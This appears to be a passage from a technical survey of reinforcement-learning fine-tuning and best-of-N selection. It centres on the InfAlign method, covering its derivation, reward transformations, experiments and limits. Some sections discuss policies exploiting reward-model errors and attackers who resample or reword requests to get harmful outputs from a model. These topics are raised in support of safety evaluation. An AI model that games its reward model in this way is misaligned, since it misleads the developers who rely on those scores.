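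*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) also found that RL models solved few new problems at small sample counts. Yang compared 20 released RL models with their starting models, all of which already reasoned at length. Yang measured new ability as the RL model's accuracy on problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight tries, counted over the whole test set, minus the same quantity with the models swapped. The result was at most 2.1 points on any of four physics and mathematics sets. Of 144 physics problems that only an RL model had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang sampled again or read the solutions. When the token limit was tight, most of the change in pass@1 came from whether the model finished its answer within the limit, so some of RL's lead on a single sample is due to output length.

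Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that coverage falls overall but argue that training also produces real gains. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 epochs with eight responses per problem. Early on, the model began solving some problems that the base model had never solved in 256 tries, but as training continued it stopped solving a larger number of others. From epoch 5 to epoch 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

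Their explanation is that most updates go to problems where further training can hardly raise pass@256. If one of eight responses is correct, the model would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 tries anyway. Rarely solved problems get few updates. If the model solves a problem with probability 0.01, all eight responses will be wrong 92% of the time, and GRPO gets no training signal from them because their rewards are equal. Updates for easier problems also change the weights that the model uses for the hard one.

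Chen, Zheng and colleagues tested this by updating only on problems where all eight sampled responses were wrong, so training could only make those wrong answers less likely. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Their full method weights each problem by how much it can still add to coverage. On OlympiadBench, it raised pass@1 from 28.5% to 37.1% and kept pass@256 at 78.5%, while a basic policy gradient lowered pass@256 to 68.7%. On the 2025 AIME, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of only three problems out of 30. These results all come from one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters.

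*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) gives further evidence that accuracy can rise without reducing coverage. Replacing a small fraction of the base model's token choices recovered most of RL's accuracy gain and gave a higher pass@256 than the RL-trained model had. The RL-trained model began its AIME responses in only 3.2 distinct ways per 16 samples, compared with 15.6 for the base model. These counts are weak evidence about coverage by themselves, because pass@k depends only on the total probability of a correct response, however similar the correct responses are.

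*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) supports the other side with a theoretical result. It treats RL as reweighting a set of solution strategies that many prompts share. If each strategy suits only some of the prompts, every update that raises average pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one prompt. If the losses reach the hardest prompts, the base model must overtake the trained model at large k. The theorem is consistent with the results of Chen, Zheng and colleagues, since the losses may fall on prompts that the trained model still solves easily within k tries.

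Small tests can't settle whether standard training hurts performance under selection. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that RL does not expand a model's abilities. In its run on Qwen3-14B, pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. On a test with 30 problems, that fall would amount to one problem.

### How many base-model samples is one RL sample worth?

A developer who can recognize good outputs could skip RL, generate more samples from the base model and keep the best. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, measured the exchange rate between RL and extra samples for images, using the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and a public version trained with RL to draw the right objects, counts, colors and positions. The exchange rate is the smallest N at which best-of-N from the base model is as accurate as one image from the RL-trained model.

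On 398 new prompts, a single image from the base model was correct 41.2% of the time, and a single image from the RL model 68.0%. An image counted as correct only if two automatic judges both approved it. With a perfect selector, the exchange rate was 7.5. Bhatnagar then used a selector that a developer could deploy, a vision-language model that estimates whether an image matches the prompt. With this selector, best-of-16 from the base model reached 58.8%, even though 75.6% of the sets of 16 contained a correct image. Best-of-32 reached 60.3%, still below a single RL image.

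The RL-trained model also stayed ahead when both models went through the same selection. With best-of-16 and the practical selector, it scored 77.8% against the base model's 58.8%. With a perfect selector, its lead shrank from 26.8 points at one image to 11.8 at 32, but the base model did not overtake it. Its images were less varied. By one measure, 32 images for the same prompt amounted to 3.1 clearly different ones, compared with 4.3 for the base model. So a loss of variety does not necessarily make a model worse under selection, at least at these sample counts. Most of the crossovers in mathematics came at larger k. For text, the standard-RL baselines of Chow and colleagues are a more direct test of best-of-N.

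The exchange rate differed greatly between prompts. For prompts that didn't specify a position, people found a correct image among the first three base images about as often as a single RL image was correct. For prompts that did, such as "a green laptop left of a pink pizza", people found a correct image among eight base images only 52% of the time, while a single RL image was correct 92% of the time. Within 128 tries, the RL-trained model solved 20 prompts that the base model didn't, and the base model solved 3 that the RL-trained model didn't. With 1,024 tries, the base model solved half of those 20.

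These differences also show how far real training can be from the RLHF optimum. On average, RL multiplied the odds of a correct image by about six, but the factor varied widely between prompts, and sampling noise could not explain 69% of that variation.

The comparison also depended on which judge scored the images. Best-of-16 from the base model trailed a single image from the RL model by 9.3 points when both automatic judges had to approve, but by 5.5 and 6.5 points in two human checks. One of the automatic judges was a vision-language model, like the selector. Under that judge alone, best-of-16 led by 2.0 points, which is within the margin of error. That judge accepted 34.7% of the wrong images that the selector had picked, but 18.8% of the wrong RL images.

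## How does InfAlign turn selection-aware training into RLHF with a changed reward?

InfAlign keeps the RLHF algorithm and changes only the reward. It ranks each sampled response against the reference policy's responses to the same prompt, then applies a fixed increasing function to that rank to get the reward. For best-of-4, the function can be as simple as e^(10u), where u is the rank. Balashankar and colleagues prove that there is always some changed reward for which RLHF gives the optimal policy for the selection step, and then show how to find a good one.

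### The objective and Lemma 1

For a given prompt, InfAlign looks for the policy π that maximizes

W_T(π ≻ π_ref) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here T is the selection procedure, which turns a policy π into a distribution T(π) over final outputs, and W_T is the inference-time win rate.

Without a selection step, RLHF with the calibrated reward solves this problem exactly. But with best-of-N, W_T is not an average of fixed scores, so it is not obvious that RLHF can solve the problem.

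Lemma 1 states that it can. For any reference policy, reward model, selection procedure and β > 0, there is a reward R whose RLHF optimum also maximizes the InfAlign objective. The proof is short:

1. Let π* be a policy that maximizes the InfAlign objective. It gives positive probability only to responses that the reference policy can also give, since the KL penalty would otherwise be infinite.
2. Define R(y) = β · log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)).
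3. The RLHF optimum for R is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β), which equals π*(y).

The proof uses no property of selection, so the same three lines would produce a reward for any policy at a finite KL divergence from the reference policy. Computing R requires π*, the policy that training is supposed to find. The lemma therefore doesn't provide a way to find π*, but it shows that changing only the reward doesn't rule π* out.

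### Theorem 1: the reward is a derivative

Theorem 1 describes R without assuming that π* is already known. At the optimum, no small shift of probability between responses can improve the objective. With a Lagrange multiplier α to keep the probabilities summing to one, this condition is

∂W_T/∂π(y) − β · (log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + α = 0 for every response y.

Solving for π gives two equations that must hold together:

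- π*(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β).
- R(y) = ∂W_T(π ≻ π_ref)/∂π(y), evaluated at π = π*.

The reward of a response is thus the rate at which the inference-time win rate rises as the response becomes more likely. Without selection, this rate is the calibrated reward for every policy, but selection makes it depend on what else the policy produces, as in the rank example. The reward and the policy therefore depend on each other.

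An obvious approach is to alternate: compute the reward for the current policy, find the RLHF optimum for that reward, and repeat. For a real model this is impractical. The derivative for a single response y is

R(y) = Σ_z C_T(z) · ∂T(π)(z)/∂π(y),

where C_T(z) is the probability that z beats the reference policy's selected output. The sum covers every possible response z, and an answer of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^470 possible forms. Each round would also need its own RLHF run. Balashankar and colleagues add that it is unclear whether the alternation would reach the optimum. A later algorithm, the non-linear GRPO of Takakura and colleagues, instead estimates the derivative from a batch of samples at each training step.

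### Why one transformation can serve every model

InfAlign avoids the huge sum by working with ranks. It restricts R to the form Φ(C(y)), where C is the calibrated reward under the reference policy and Φ is a reward transformation. The calibrated reward keeps the order of the responses, doesn't change under any increasing rescaling of the reward model, and is uniform on [0, 1] for responses from the reference policy.

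These properties remove the details of the model from the problem. If the reference policy is uniform over ranks, the RLHF optimum for Φ(C(y)) has the density

f(u) = exp(Φ(u)/β) / ∫ exp(Φ(v)/β) dv, with v from 0 to 1,

at rank u. Neither the prompt, the reference policy nor the reward model appears in it. The KL divergence between the two policies is also the same whether one computes it over responses or over ranks, because each response has its own rank. It equals

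KL = (1/β) · ∫ Φ(u) f(u) du − ln ∫ exp(Φ(u)/β) du.

As a result, a given β moves the policy equally far on every prompt. With a raw reward model, the policy would move further on prompts where the scores are widely spread.

The selection procedure must also work on ranks. Balashankar and colleagues define a calibrated procedure as one whose output distribution is proportional to π(y) · g(C_π(y)), where C_π(y) is the rank of y among the policy's own responses and g is a fixed function. For best-of-N, g(c) = c^(N−1), and for worst-of-N, g(c) = (1 − c)^(N−1). Takakura and colleagues also consider drawing the number of samples from a Poisson distribution, which makes g an exponential function.

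If F(u) is the probability that one sample from the trained policy ranks at or below u, the trained policy's selected output has a density proportional to f(u) · g(F(u)), and the reference policy's selected output has a density proportional to g(u). It follows (Theorem 2) that, for a calibrated procedure, the inference-time win rate and the KL divergence depend only on Φ, β and the procedure. A developer can therefore compare transformations on a toy model whose responses are numbers between 0 and 1, then use the best one on a real model.

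Theorem 3 gives the win rates for the two main cases. The best-of-N formula is the one used in the earlier rank example. The worst-of-N win rate is

N ∫ (1 − F(u))^N · (1 − u)^(N−1) du, with u from 0 to 1.

Majority voting is not a calibrated procedure, because its result depends on how many samples agree, not on their ranks. Balashankar and colleagues also tested a system that keeps sampling until a response passes the reference policy's 85th percentile. This system is not calibrated either, because its threshold is a rank among the reference policy's responses rather than the trained policy's. Its win rate can still be calculated in rank space, so being calibrated is sufficient for this approach but not necessary.

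### The transformation for best-of-N

In rank space, Theorem 1 becomes a problem about a single curve. Corollary 2 gives the result, which takes three steps for best-of-N:

1. Add a small amount of probability ε at rank u. F(v) rises by ε for every v ≥ u and does not change below u.
2. F(v)^N then rises by N · F(v)^(N−1) · ε for v ≥ u.
3. The win rate contains −N ∫ F(v)^N · v^(N−1) dv, so its rate of change is

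Φ(u) = −N² ∫ F(v)^(N−1) · v^(N−1) dv, with v from u to 1.

The values of Φ are negative because the calculation adds probability at u without removing it elsewhere. Only differences between rewards matter, and Φ rises from its lowest value at u = 0 to zero at u = 1. The second equation has the same exponential form as before, where f(u) is proportional to exp(Φ(u)/β) and F is the cumulative distribution of f.

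The slope of Φ at rank u is the product of two factors, N · F(u)^(N−1) and N · u^(N−1). The first measures how much the trained policy's selected output changes when a little probability moves from just below u to just above it. The second is the density of the reference policy's selected output at u, which determines how often such a move turns a loss into a win. Both factors are small when u is low, so for best-of-N the reward should be almost flat at low ranks and steep at high ranks.

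This agrees with the derivative that Takakura and colleagues found for the expected reward after best-of-N. A response of rank u beats the reference policy's selected output with probability u^N, and using u^N as the reward in their formula gives Corollary 2. Their concavity proof also applies, so for best-of-N the two equations have exactly one solution, which is the optimum.

When β is very large, the policy stays close to the reference policy, so F(v) is close to v. For N = 4, Φ is then (16/7) · u^7 plus a constant. For smaller β, F changes with β, so the exact transformation Φ also changes and has to be computed numerically.

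Simple alternation can fail even in rank space. With N = 4 and β = 0.14, starting from the reference policy, the first reward is (16/7) · u^7, and its RLHF optimum puts nearly two-thirds of the probability on the top 1% of ranks. Adding more probability at the top of such a concentrated policy helps little, so the second reward is almost flat. Its RLHF optimum is close to the reference policy, with a density for the best responses only about 1.4 times that for the worst. The third reward is therefore close to the first. To avoid this, a solver must move only part of the way at each step, which takes little compute for a curve on [0, 1] but would take a lot if every step were an RLHF run.

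For worst-of-N, the same derivation gives

Φ(u) = −N² ∫ (1 − v)^(N−1) · (1 − F(v))^(N−1) dv, with v from u to 1.

Its slope is N² · (1 − u)^(N−1) · (1 − F(u))^(N−1), which is large when u is small and nearly zero when u is near 1, so training should concentrate on eliminating the worst responses. The win rate is convex in the policy here, so the concavity argument doesn't apply, and a solution of the two equations may not be the optimum.

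### IPO and best-of-N distillation as special cases

Two earlier alignment methods correspond to particular choices of Φ. The identity, Φ(u) = u, gives the objective of identity preference optimization (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues introduced in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024). IPO maximizes the probability that people prefer the policy's response to one from a comparison policy, minus a KL penalty. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes the IPO reward with the reference policy as the comparison policy. If a reward model decides each comparison, this reward is the calibrated reward.

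Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues wanted a bounded reward. Standard RLHF in effect uses the log-odds of the preference probability, which are infinite when one response always wins. Suppose people prefer a response 80% of the time, but it wins all of the few comparisons in the data. The optimal policy fitted to this data never gives the losing response, however strong the KL penalty. With the identity function in place of the log-odds, the reward cannot exceed 1, so the penalty still limits how far the policy moves from the reference model.

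Their general objective also contains an adjustable function, Ψ, but it cannot replace Φ here. Ψ transforms each pairwise preference before averaging, while Φ transforms the average. When a reward model decides the comparisons, every preference is 0 or 1, apart from ties, so the average of Ψ is Ψ(0) + (Ψ(1) − Ψ(0)) · C(y). For any finite increasing Ψ, this only shifts and rescales the calibrated reward C(y), so changing Ψ has the same effect as changing β.

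The logarithm, Φ(u) = log u, gives best-of-N distillation. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) derived this reward from the best-of-N distribution in *BOND*. They note that the logarithm, being concave, encourages a model to avoid bad responses more than to find good ones. They conjecture that this, together with the use of ranks, makes the reward harder to exploit. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the same objective in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* by minimizing the KL divergence from the trained policy to the best-of-N distribution. They showed that, if C counts only strict wins, (N − 1) · E[log C(y)] − KL(π ‖ π_ref) is a lower bound on the quantity they maximize.

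The logarithm's emphasis on avoiding bad responses is wasted when selection will discard them anyway. The logarithm is ten times as steep at rank 0.1 as at the top, but for best-of-4 near the reference policy, the ideal slope at rank 0.1 is a millionth of the slope at the top.

The formula for the win rate makes the cost explicit. Distillation from best-of-m gives F(u) = u^m, and the best-of-N win rate becomes

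1 − N ∫ u^(mN + N − 1) du = m/(m + 1).

A perfectly distilled model's margin over the reference policy does not depend on N, the number of samples each draws.

### Exponential transformations

The exact transformation is awkward to use, since it has no simple formula and changes with β. Balashankar and colleagues therefore propose the family

Φ_t(u) = sign(t) · e^(tu).

A positive t makes the reward steepest at the top ranks, which suits best-of-N, and a negative t makes it steepest at the bottom, which suits worst-of-N. In InfAlign's curves of win rate against KL divergence, the exact solution was best, but t = 5 was almost as good for best-of-2, t = 10 for best-of-4, t = −5 for worst-of-2, and t = −10 for worst-of-4. The identity and the logarithm did worse in all four cases, though the identity did better than the logarithm for best-of-N and worse for worst-of-N.

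The table shows how large these differences are at a KL budget of ln 2 ≈ 0.693, the same budget as in the earlier rank example. Its values come from a separate numerical calculation using the formulas of Theorem 3, not from the paper.

| Reward transformation | One sample | Best-of-4 | Worst-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log u (distillation) | 0.812 | 0.812 | 0.961 |
| u (IPO) | 0.815 | 0.836 | 0.933 |
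| e^(10u) | 0.750 | 0.904 | 0.716 |
| Exact solution for best-of-4 | 0.734 | 0.907 | 0.694 |
| −e^(−10u) | 0.787 | 0.738 | 0.976 |

For best-of-4, e^(10u) beats the identity by nearly 7 points of win rate and comes within half a point of the exact solution, which has a quite different shape. As a share of the slope at the top, the slope at rank 0.9 is 37% for e^(10u) and only about 9% for the exact solution. The win rate changes little near its maximum, so a rough approximation of the best curve is good enough.

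The table also shows the drawbacks of this specialization. A model trained with e^(10u) loses 6.5 points of win rate when only one sample is drawn and does much worse than the other approximations when the worst of four samples counts. Since attackers can also resample, a transformation that improves helpfulness under best-of-N could be a poor choice for a safety reward.

The rows use very different values of β. Keeping the KL divergence at ln 2 requires a β of 0.19 for the identity but about 6,200 for e^(10u), because e^(10u) rises from 1 to about 22,000. Comparing two transformations at the same β is therefore meaningless unless they are on a common scale. A fair comparison uses the same KL divergence for both.

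### What the derivation assumes

Lemma 1 and Theorem 1 are very general, but using a single transformation for all models requires stronger assumptions. The most technical is that responses form a continuum without ties, which is usually a good approximation for long answers. Sessa and colleagues derive the exact reward for distillation when outputs are discrete. It adds a correction between 0 and (log N)/(N − 1), or at most 0.46 for N = 4, and they found that omitting it made little difference in training. Amini and colleagues also report that training on their lower bound was competitive with training on the exact objective.

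A transformation designed for a continuum of responses works less well for short answers, where a single response can have a high probability. If the reference policy gives the best response with probability 0.3, that response has a calibrated reward of 0.85, and best-of-4 from the reference policy already finds it 76% of the time. The transformation increases mostly above 0.85, where this prompt has no responses.

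The derivation also uses the same reward r to pick the best of the N samples and to judge whether the selected response beats the reference policy's. Balashankar and colleagues acknowledge that developers often evaluate with a different judge, and they use a separate one in their own experiments. The assumption of a single reward matters more for e^(10u) than for the identity, because e^(10u) depends most on how well the reward model orders the best responses. If the highest-scoring responses exploit errors in the reward model, the transformation will favor those responses.

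Takakura and colleagues criticize InfAlign for handling only one reward and only win rates. With several rewards, a response has several ranks, and because these are correlated, no single uniform distribution describes the reference policy. If the objective is expected reward instead of win rate, its derivative under best-of-N depends on how the rewards are spaced, so the transformation would have to change with the prompt and the reward model.

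Even when the objective is a win rate, the changed reward depends on the opponent. The slope of Φ includes the factor N · u^(N−1) because the reference policy also gets N samples. Against a single response from the reference policy, that factor would be 1 and the slope would be N · F(u)^(N−1). The reward would still favor the top ranks, but less strongly. Developers should therefore choose the opponent based on how much they value excellent responses over good ones.

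InfAlign also has to estimate the ranks. Before training, it draws K responses per prompt from the reference policy, then estimates a new response's rank as the share of them it beats. Balashankar and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated rank is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2K)) of the true one. For K = 100 and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.14. Typical errors are smaller, particularly near the top, but e^(10u) magnifies them. Underestimating a rank by 0.05 reduces the reward by 39%. Responses that beat all 100 samples get an estimated rank of 1, so they all receive the same reward. This matters because, at a KL budget of ln 2, the ideal policy for e^(10u) puts 13% of its probability on the top 1% of ranks.

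Finally, a real network with shared weights may never reach the optimum. The transformed reward has the right maximizer, but its average is not the inference-time win rate, so the two can rank suboptimal policies differently. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the gains in the table carry over to a trained language model.

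## What did InfAlign's calibrated rewards achieve in experiments?

InfAlign brought modest gains over standard methods at the same KL divergence. Balashankar and colleagues report best-of-4 win rates up to 3% higher for helpful dialogue and up to 8% higher for summaries, and worst-of-4 win rates up to 5% higher for harmlessness. The experiments used models from 2023, and another model judged the outputs. No other group appears to have published a replication.

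### The InfAlign-CTRL algorithm

The practical version of the method is InfAlign-CTRL, short for calibrate-and-transform reinforcement learning. It has four steps:

1. For each training prompt, draw K = 100 responses from the reference policy, score them with the reward model, and store the scores.
2. During training, score each new response and estimate its rank u as the share of the 100 stored scores that it matches or exceeds.
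3. Apply the reward transformation, such as e^(10u) for best-of-4 or −e^(−10u) for worst-of-4.
4. Give the result to PPO as the reward, with the usual KL penalty.

For best-of-4, a response that beats 93 of the 100 gets a reward of about 10,900, and one that beats 96 gets about 14,800. Dividing the reward by its maximum, e^10, lowers the β for a KL budget of ln 2 from about 6,200 to 0.28.

Raw scores approximate these ranks poorly. Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 reference responses to each of 10 prompts on a scale from 0 to 1, and found that the score differed from the true rank by 0.22 on average. Applying the same function to the scores for every prompt, such as a square or a square root, still left an average error above 0.15. Calibrating each prompt's scores by their own quantiles reduced the error to 0.02.

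Calibration takes about 29% of total training time by the paper's estimate. This figure seems to come from counting the 100 reference responses drawn for each prompt as 100 forward passes. Training lasted the equivalent of 80 epochs, each equal to about three forward passes per prompt because backpropagation takes twice as much compute as a forward pass. Training therefore adds 240 passes, and 100/340 is 29%. The share would be 77% for a run of only 10 epochs. The stored scores don't depend on β or on the transformation, so a developer who trains nine models with different values of β needs to calibrate only once, and calibration's share drops to about 4%. A new reference policy or reward model requires new scores.

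### Models, data and baselines

The policies were versions of PaLM-2 S, one of the smaller models in a family Google released in 2023. The first two tasks were helpfulness and harmlessness in dialogue, using Anthropic's data, in which each conversation has two candidate replies and a label for the one a person preferred. The reference policy for both was PaLM-2 S after supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies. Balashankar and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each task, on about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. The third task was summarizing Reddit posts.

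A larger model, PaLM-2 M, served as the judge. It agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time.

The baselines were PPO on the uncalibrated reward, IPO, and two best-of-N distillation methods, BOND and BoNBoN. Balashankar and colleagues trained each method at several strengths of the KL penalty and plotted win rate against KL divergence.

None of these baselines accounts for the selection step, so the experiments show only that InfAlign-CTRL can beat methods built for a single sample. They do not compare it with other selection-aware training, such as the best-of-N fine-tuning of Chow and colleagues.

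### Results for best-of-N

For best-of-4, the exponential transformation with t = 10 worked best on helpfulness, as the calculation in rank space had predicted. The benefit was larger at N = 32 than at N = 2 for both best-of-N and worst-of-N.

We would expect this for best-of-N from the rank example. With a KL budget of ln 2, the RLHF optimum has a best-of-32 win rate of 0.840, hardly more than its 0.836 for best-of-4. A policy with the same budget reaches a best-of-32 win rate of 0.945 by spreading 33.7% of its probability evenly over the top 2% of ranks and the rest evenly over the ranks below. The possible gain is at least 10 points at N = 32, compared with about 7 at N = 4.

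The gains should also depend on how far training moves the policy. In the rank example, the RLHF optimum at a KL divergence of 2 already has a best-of-4 win rate of 0.952, so no transformation could add more than 5 points. A figure such as "up to 8%" describes the largest gain across KL divergences, and a developer with a larger or smaller KL budget may see less.

The exponential transformations also beat the baselines when the system kept sampling until a response passed the reference policy's 85th percentile, with at most 32 tries. For this procedure, the ideal model predicts only slightly fewer tries than with the RLHF optimum. With a budget of ln 2 and no cap on tries, the reference policy needs 6.7 tries on average, the RLHF optimum 1.8, and the optimum for e^(10u) 1.7. Any response above the threshold ends the search, so raising responses further above it doesn't reduce the number of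 tries.

### Calibration without a selection step

Calibration helps even when the model generates only one response. With the identity transformation, InfAlign-CTRL had a higher standard win rate than the baselines for helpfulness and harmlessness, and otherwise performed about the same.

This is a little surprising, because IPO has the same ideal objective. Balashankar and colleagues attribute the difference to better estimates of the win rate. IPO learns from existing pairs of responses, while InfAlign-CTRL compares each new response with 100 responses from the reference policy. In their tests, calibrating with a single reference response gave no gain. Using a median estimated from seven responses helped, and using one estimated from 100 helped more.

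Part of InfAlign-CTRL's advantage over uncalibrated PPO under best-of-4 must therefore come from calibration, which is unrelated to selection. We need to compare e^(10u) with the identity on the same calibrated reward to isolate the effect of the transformation. In an early set of runs for helpfulness, the exponential version performed best of all the models, so the transformation also helped.

GRPO, which Balashankar and colleagues also compared with their method, corrects for some differences between prompts. It subtracts the group's average reward and usually divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes differences in level and spread but preserves the relative gaps between scores. If three responses score 1, 2 and 10, the second gap is still eight times the first after GRPO's adjustment, whereas ranks depend only on the order. GRPO's group also comes from the current policy,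 so a response of fixed quality gets a lower adjusted score as the policy improves. GRPO doesn't make the reward steeper at the top ranks, so a developer who uses it and plans to deploy with best-of-N could still benefit from transforming the reward first.

### Why did an earlier version report larger gains?

Balashankar and colleagues presented the final paper at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2025. An earlier version had claimed considerably more.

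| | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Rescaling by the median score | Rank among 100 responses |
| Best-of-4, helpfulness | 8–12% | up to 3% |
| Best-of-4, summaries | no experiment | up to 8% |
| Worst-of-N, harmlessness | 4–9% | up to 5% |

The drop for helpfulness is larger than the two headline ranges suggest, because the final paper's 8% comes from the new summarization task.

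The calibration method changed between versions. The earlier method raised each score, which lay between 0 and 1, to the power that gave the reference policy's median response a value of 0.5. If the median score is 0.8, the power is 3.1, and a response that scores 0.9 gets 0.72 whether it beats 75% or 99% of the reference responses. The rescaling is accurate near the median but can be badly wrong for the highest-scoring responses, which matter most for best-of-N.

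But better calibration should have increased the gains, since matching more quantiles than just the median improved the results in the earlier version's tests. A change in the comparison is a more likely explanation. The earlier version reports the 8–12% as an advantage over the uncalibrated model, although its conclusion describes the same figure as an advantage over existing preference optimization methods in general. The final version reports its 3–8% as an advantage over a range of leading methods. If so, much of the original gain came from beating a weak baseline, and the final figures are the ones to use.

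The final paper's paragraph on harmlessness still refers to median calibration. Either that experiment used the older procedure or the text is out of date, so the worst-of-N result may not test the algorithm described above.

### Worst-of-N as a safety objective

A model that rarely gives harmful responses can still be unsafe if an attacker tries many times. If the model gives a harmful response to some prompt with probability q, an attacker who tries N times gets at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. For q = 0.001, that is 0.4% with four tries and 63% with 1,000. Reducing q to 0.0001 lowers the probability with 1,000 tries to 10%.

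InfAlign's worst-of-N objective assumes that an attacker gets the worst of N responses. With the transformation −e^(−10u), half of the reward's total increase occurs in the lowest 7% of ranks.

However, the win rate is a relative measure, and safety is usually an absolute requirement. Suppose the reference policy gives harmful responses to a prompt 60% of the time, and training produces the top-half policy from the earlier example, which never gives the worse half of the reference policy's responses. That policy has a worst-of-4 win rate of 0.97, but 20% of its responses to this prompt are still harmful, and a set of four includes a harmful one 59% of the time. The reward gives little incentive to remove the remaining harmful responses. Moving a response to this prompt from rank 0.3 to rank 0.7 makes it harmless but increases the reward by only 0.05, while moving one from rank 0 to rank 0.1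 increases the reward by 0.63, even though the response is still harmful.

Ranking can also hide large differences in reward when harmful responses are rare. If the reference policy gives a harmful response once in 1,000 tries, there is about a 90% chance that none of the 100 stored responses is harmful. In that case, a harmful response that appears during training gets an estimated rank of 0. A clumsy but harmless response that scores just below all 100 gets the same rank, even if the reward model scored the harmful one far lower.

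Training directly on the probability that all N responses are safe, (1 − q)^N, would avoid both problems, but it would concentrate on prompts where the model is already nearly safe. Reducing q by a small amount raises this probability by N(1 − q)^(N−1) times that amount. For N = 100, the multiplier is 91 when q = 0.001 and 0.003 when q = 0.1, so prompts where the model fails one time in ten would have almost no effect on training. InfAlign's ranks don't have this bias because they use the same scale for every prompt.

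Drawing N independent responses describes an attacker who repeats one request. It also describes ordinary use by millions of people, some of whom will get the model's worst responses without trying. But a determined attacker will usually change the request between attempts and learn from earlier failures, so the attempts are neither independent nor drawn from one distribution.

Suppose a request can be worded 100 ways, and the model gives a harmful response with probability 0.0001 for 99 of them and 0.5 for the last. An attacker who repeats a typical wording 100 times gets a harmful response about 1% of the time, while one who tries each wording once gets one about 50% of the time. Training for worst-of-N on the typical wordings would help little unless what the model learned carried over to the unusual one. The defense then depends more on the range of training prompts than on the reward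 transformation. Worst-of-N is best understood as a minimum standard, because a model that fails against simple repetition will also fail against an attacker who adapts.

### How much do 100 samples limit the method?

The bound of 0.14 on rank error covers all ranks at once, so it overstates the typical error. For a response with true rank u, the standard error is √(u(1 − u)/K), which is 0.05 at the median, 0.022 at rank 0.95 and 0.010 at rank 0.99. At rank 0.95, a typical error changes the reward by a little over 20%.

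Such errors never reverse the order of two responses to the same prompt, since a higher score always matches or exceeds at least as many of the stored scores. They only distort the gaps between rewards and create ties. The distortions also largely cancel across prompts. Averaged over all possible sets of 100 reference responses, the reward at rank u is

(1 + u · (e^0.1 − 1))^100,

which exceeds e^(10u) by 13% at the median, where the reward is small anyway, and by 2% at rank 0.95. Within one prompt the errors don't cancel, however long training continues, because the algorithm draws its reference responses only once.

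Ties among the top-ranked responses are the more serious limit, and they matter more when N is larger. For best-of-4, the reference policy's selected response has a median rank of 0.84, so about 16 of the 100 stored responses lie above it. If the reward were flat over the top 1% of ranks, the best-of-4 win rate at a budget of ln 2 would fall by less than 0.1 points in the rank example. For best-of-32, the median rank is 0.979, so only about two stored responses lie above it. Near the reference policy, half of the ideal reward's total increase falls within the top 1.1% of ranks, which contain about one stored response on average.

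The larger gains at N = 32 show that coarse ranks don't cancel the benefit, but finer ranks might have increased it. Drawing 1,000 reference responses would put about ten in the top 1%, but calibration would then take 81% of the compute of a single 80-epoch run. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 would require about 18,400 reference responses. Using the raw scores to distinguish between responses that beat all 100 reference responses would take less compute.

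Calibration can also exaggerate small differences in quality. Even if a model's responses to a prompt are nearly equal, it spreads their scores from 0 to 1, and e^(10u) then rewards the top few far more than the rest. If the reward model can't rank them reliably, the policy uses its KL budget to fit noise. With a raw reward, that prompt would have little influence. This could matter more for newer models whose earlier training has already made their responses less varied.

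### How far can we trust the judge?

A judge that agrees with people 77% of the time can understate or overstate the gains. If its errors are random, a policy that truly wins with probability w appears to win with probability 0.77w + 0.23(1 − w), so the measured gain would be only 54% of the true gain. A true gain of 7 points, the size predicted by the rank example, would be measured as 3.8. The 3% measured for helpfulness could therefore reflect a considerably larger real improvement.

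Errors that the judge shares with the training reward have the opposite effect. For helpfulness, Balashankar and colleagues used a PaLM-2 M reward model trained on the same Anthropic preference data as the smaller one that guided training. If both models overrate long or confident answers, for example, a policy can score higher with the judge without becoming more helpful. Best-of-4 selection makes this worse because it favors responses that the reward model overrates. The 77% may also be too high for these comparisons if the selected responses are closer in quality than the pairs that people labeled. Human ratings of the selected responses would show most directly which effect is larger.

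### Later work

As of December 2026, InfAlign-CTRL appears to have no published replication and no test on a recent model. The closest follow-up, Takakura and colleagues' non-linear GRPO, doesn't use a fixed transformation, so it doesn't test InfAlign's. The results on PaLM-2 S, an older model, also don't show whether the gains persist when the reference policy is already strong.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) takes another approach to safety, targeting the probability of bad outputs directly. Ordinary sampling seldom produces rare outputs, which makes them hard to train against. If a harmful response has a probability of 0.0001, there is only about a 10% chance that it appears in 1,000 samples, and training can't penalize a response that is never sampled. Probabilistic inference offers ways to deliberately sample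 from the rare parts of a model's distribution.

*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) studies reliability across prompts instead of across repeated samples. Its goal is to preserve a model's safe behavior during further fine-tuning. For each prompt in a safety dataset, it measures how much fine-tuning has lowered the log-probability of the desired safe response. A common approach limits the average drop, but the paper proves that a model can meet this limit and still get worse on a substantial share of prompts. For example, if the log-probability rises by 0.1 on 90 prompts and falls by 0.9 on ten others, the average change is zero, but the safe response has become 59% less likely on those ten prompts. The paper therefore proposes chance constraints, which limit how often a failure may occur.

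The same objection applies to InfAlign's safety results. A worst-of-4 win rate averages over prompts, so it could rise by 5% even if the trained model became easier to misuse on some of them. An attacker who can choose the prompt will look for those.

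## How can a model be fine-tuned directly through the best-of-N step?

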